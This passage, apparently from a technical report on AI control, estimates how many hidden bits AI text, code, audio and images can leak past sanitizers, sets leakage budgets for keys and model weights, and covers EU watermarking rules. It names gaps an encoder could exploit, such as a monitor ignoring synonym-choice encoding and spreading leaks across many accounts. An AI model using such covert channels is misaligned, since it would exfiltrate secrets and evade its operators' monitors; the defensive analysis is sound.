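Since no sanitizer for mixed outputs stops all leakage, an operator has to decide how much is tolerable. The best-known thresholds come from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers. The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the criteria's first publication to August 1983. The Orange Book classes a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, given the drawbacks of slowing them further.

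These thresholds protect large secrets much better than small ones. At 1 bit per second, stealing a one-terabyte file, such as the weights of a large model, would take about 250,000 years. A 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. A yes-or-no signal, such as whether to reject a loan, would take one second.

For AI outputs, bits per output is a more useful measure than bits per second. The table shows how many outputs a sender would need to transmit a 256-bit key, based on results from the earlier sections.

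| Output | Treatment | Bits delivered | Outputs for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 2 | 128 |
| Program with a RoCoMark message | Most aggressive rewrite by a model | 0.4 | 640 |
| Three-second clip with AudioSeal | MP3 at 32 kbps | 16 | 16 |
| Three-second clip with DeltaMark | EnCodec at 6 kbps | 5 | 52 |
| Image with Chunky Seal | None | 1,024 | A quarter of one image |
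| Image with SNW | Eight diffusion steps | 112 | 3 |

The rows come from different sanitizers and payload designs, so they don't rank the four media fairly. The 1,024 bits are the nominal payload, of which about 930 survive moderate JPEG compression. The text figure is the approximate maximum that Roger and Greenblatt measured, using encoders that hid at most 30 bits per answer. The program messages were only four bits long. A sender who designed a payload for a particular sanitizer might do better in any row.

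The differences are still large enough to guide a builder. If an agent sends a paraphrased answer, an audio clip passed through EnCodec and an image passed through eight diffusion steps, together they could carry 2 + 5 + 112 = 119 hidden bits, so three such replies would be enough to send the key. The image accounts for 94% of the total, and even a perfect paraphraser would remove only two more bits. The builder should first remove the image if it is decorative, or redraw it from a short description.

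With these numbers, the operator can add up how many bits each output could leak and change the secret before the total gets too high. For a 256-bit key, the limit has to be well below 256 bits, because an attacker who has 200 of them can try all 2⁵⁶ possibilities for the rest. A limit of 128 bits would leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is far too many to search. At 2 bits per answer, that limit would mean a new key after 64 answers.

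Basing this calculation on an average can be dangerous. Roger and Greenblatt's 2 bits per answer could mean that about 8% of answers deliver a whole 30-bit code and the rest deliver nothing. About a quarter of 64-answer runs would then deliver at least seven codes, or 210 bits. The operator should therefore set the limit so that even an unlucky run leaves enough of the key unknown.

Metere's monitor has a ledger that could enforce such a budget. It keeps an allowance of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a set rate, and it delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. Each character in a block of encoded data counts as 6 bits, a deliberate overestimate of the leak. But the ledger counts only data that looks random, so it deducts nothing for a message hidden in the choice of synonyms or examples, even though those choices are the most likely to survive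 sanitizing. It would be safer to assume that every output, suspicious or not, leaks as many bits as tests have shown can get through, and to deduct that amount.

A receiver can also get around separate allowances for each destination by using many accounts. If a popular assistant gives a million answers a day and each leaks 2 bits, the total is about 23 bits per second, between the Orange Book's two thresholds, though a receiver would have to read every answer to get that much. The operator should therefore keep one total for each secret, covering every output from any copy of the model that has been exposed to that secret.

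### Watermarks that the law requires

Sanitizers remove hidden marks, and European law now requires AI providers to add some. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their outputs in a form that software can read. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market since December 2, 2026, the deadline set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

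The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* is a voluntary way to show compliance, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. The code relies on both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Providers can also keep a log or fingerprint of each output. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the marks must withstand ordinary processing, such as screenshots, and deliberate attempts to remove them.

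A sanitizer that writes only the pixels to a new file deletes the signed metadata. Resynthesis can erase the watermark. Paraphrasing can erase a mark in the wording, so text providers face this problem too. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models.

Having the sanitizer preserve a watermark would create a new channel for hidden messages, because it would have to preserve the pattern that carries the watermark, and a sender could put a payload in the same pattern. It is better to sanitize first and then add the watermark with a component that the sender can't influence. That component should mark every output, because otherwise a sender could signal by controlling which outputs are marked. It should also choose the watermark's message itself. For text, the paraphrasing model can add the watermark as it writes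 the new version.

A new mark should work even if traces of an old one remain. In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* (2025), Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues put pairs of marks into 1,020 images, using eight watermarking methods. When the two methods were different, the second mark was usually almost as readable as it would have been alone. The first mark often remained readable too, which surprised the researchers. Using the same method twice erased the first message. Two marks also degraded the picture more than one did.

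This helps with provenance but makes sanitizing harder. A builder can't rely on a legal watermark to overwrite a hidden message, because the sender will probably use a different method. The sanitizer has to remove the message before the watermark is added, and both steps damage the image.

The order is harder to arrange when one company sanitizes the outputs of another company's model. IPTC notes that providers who sign the code must forbid their users to strip metadata intentionally. Signatories must also keep existing metadata marks, as far as technically feasible, when their own AI systems transform someone else's content. That rule seems to cover a diffusion model or paraphraser used as a sanitizer. The old signature can't stay valid, because it no longer matches the altered file. The sanitizer could check the old signature, copy the content's origin into a few fixed fields and sign the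 new file, but whether that counts as keeping the mark is a legal question.

Mixed outputs also complicate marking. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a requirement that the text, sound and pictures in one output carry compatible marks. If separate sanitizers process the parts, one final component should therefore mark them all.

Under the code, providers have to offer free tools that detect their marks, so a builder can check a sanitized output for the old watermark before adding the new one. If the tool still detects the old watermark, a hidden message of similar design could have survived too. A negative result shows only that this particular mark is gone.
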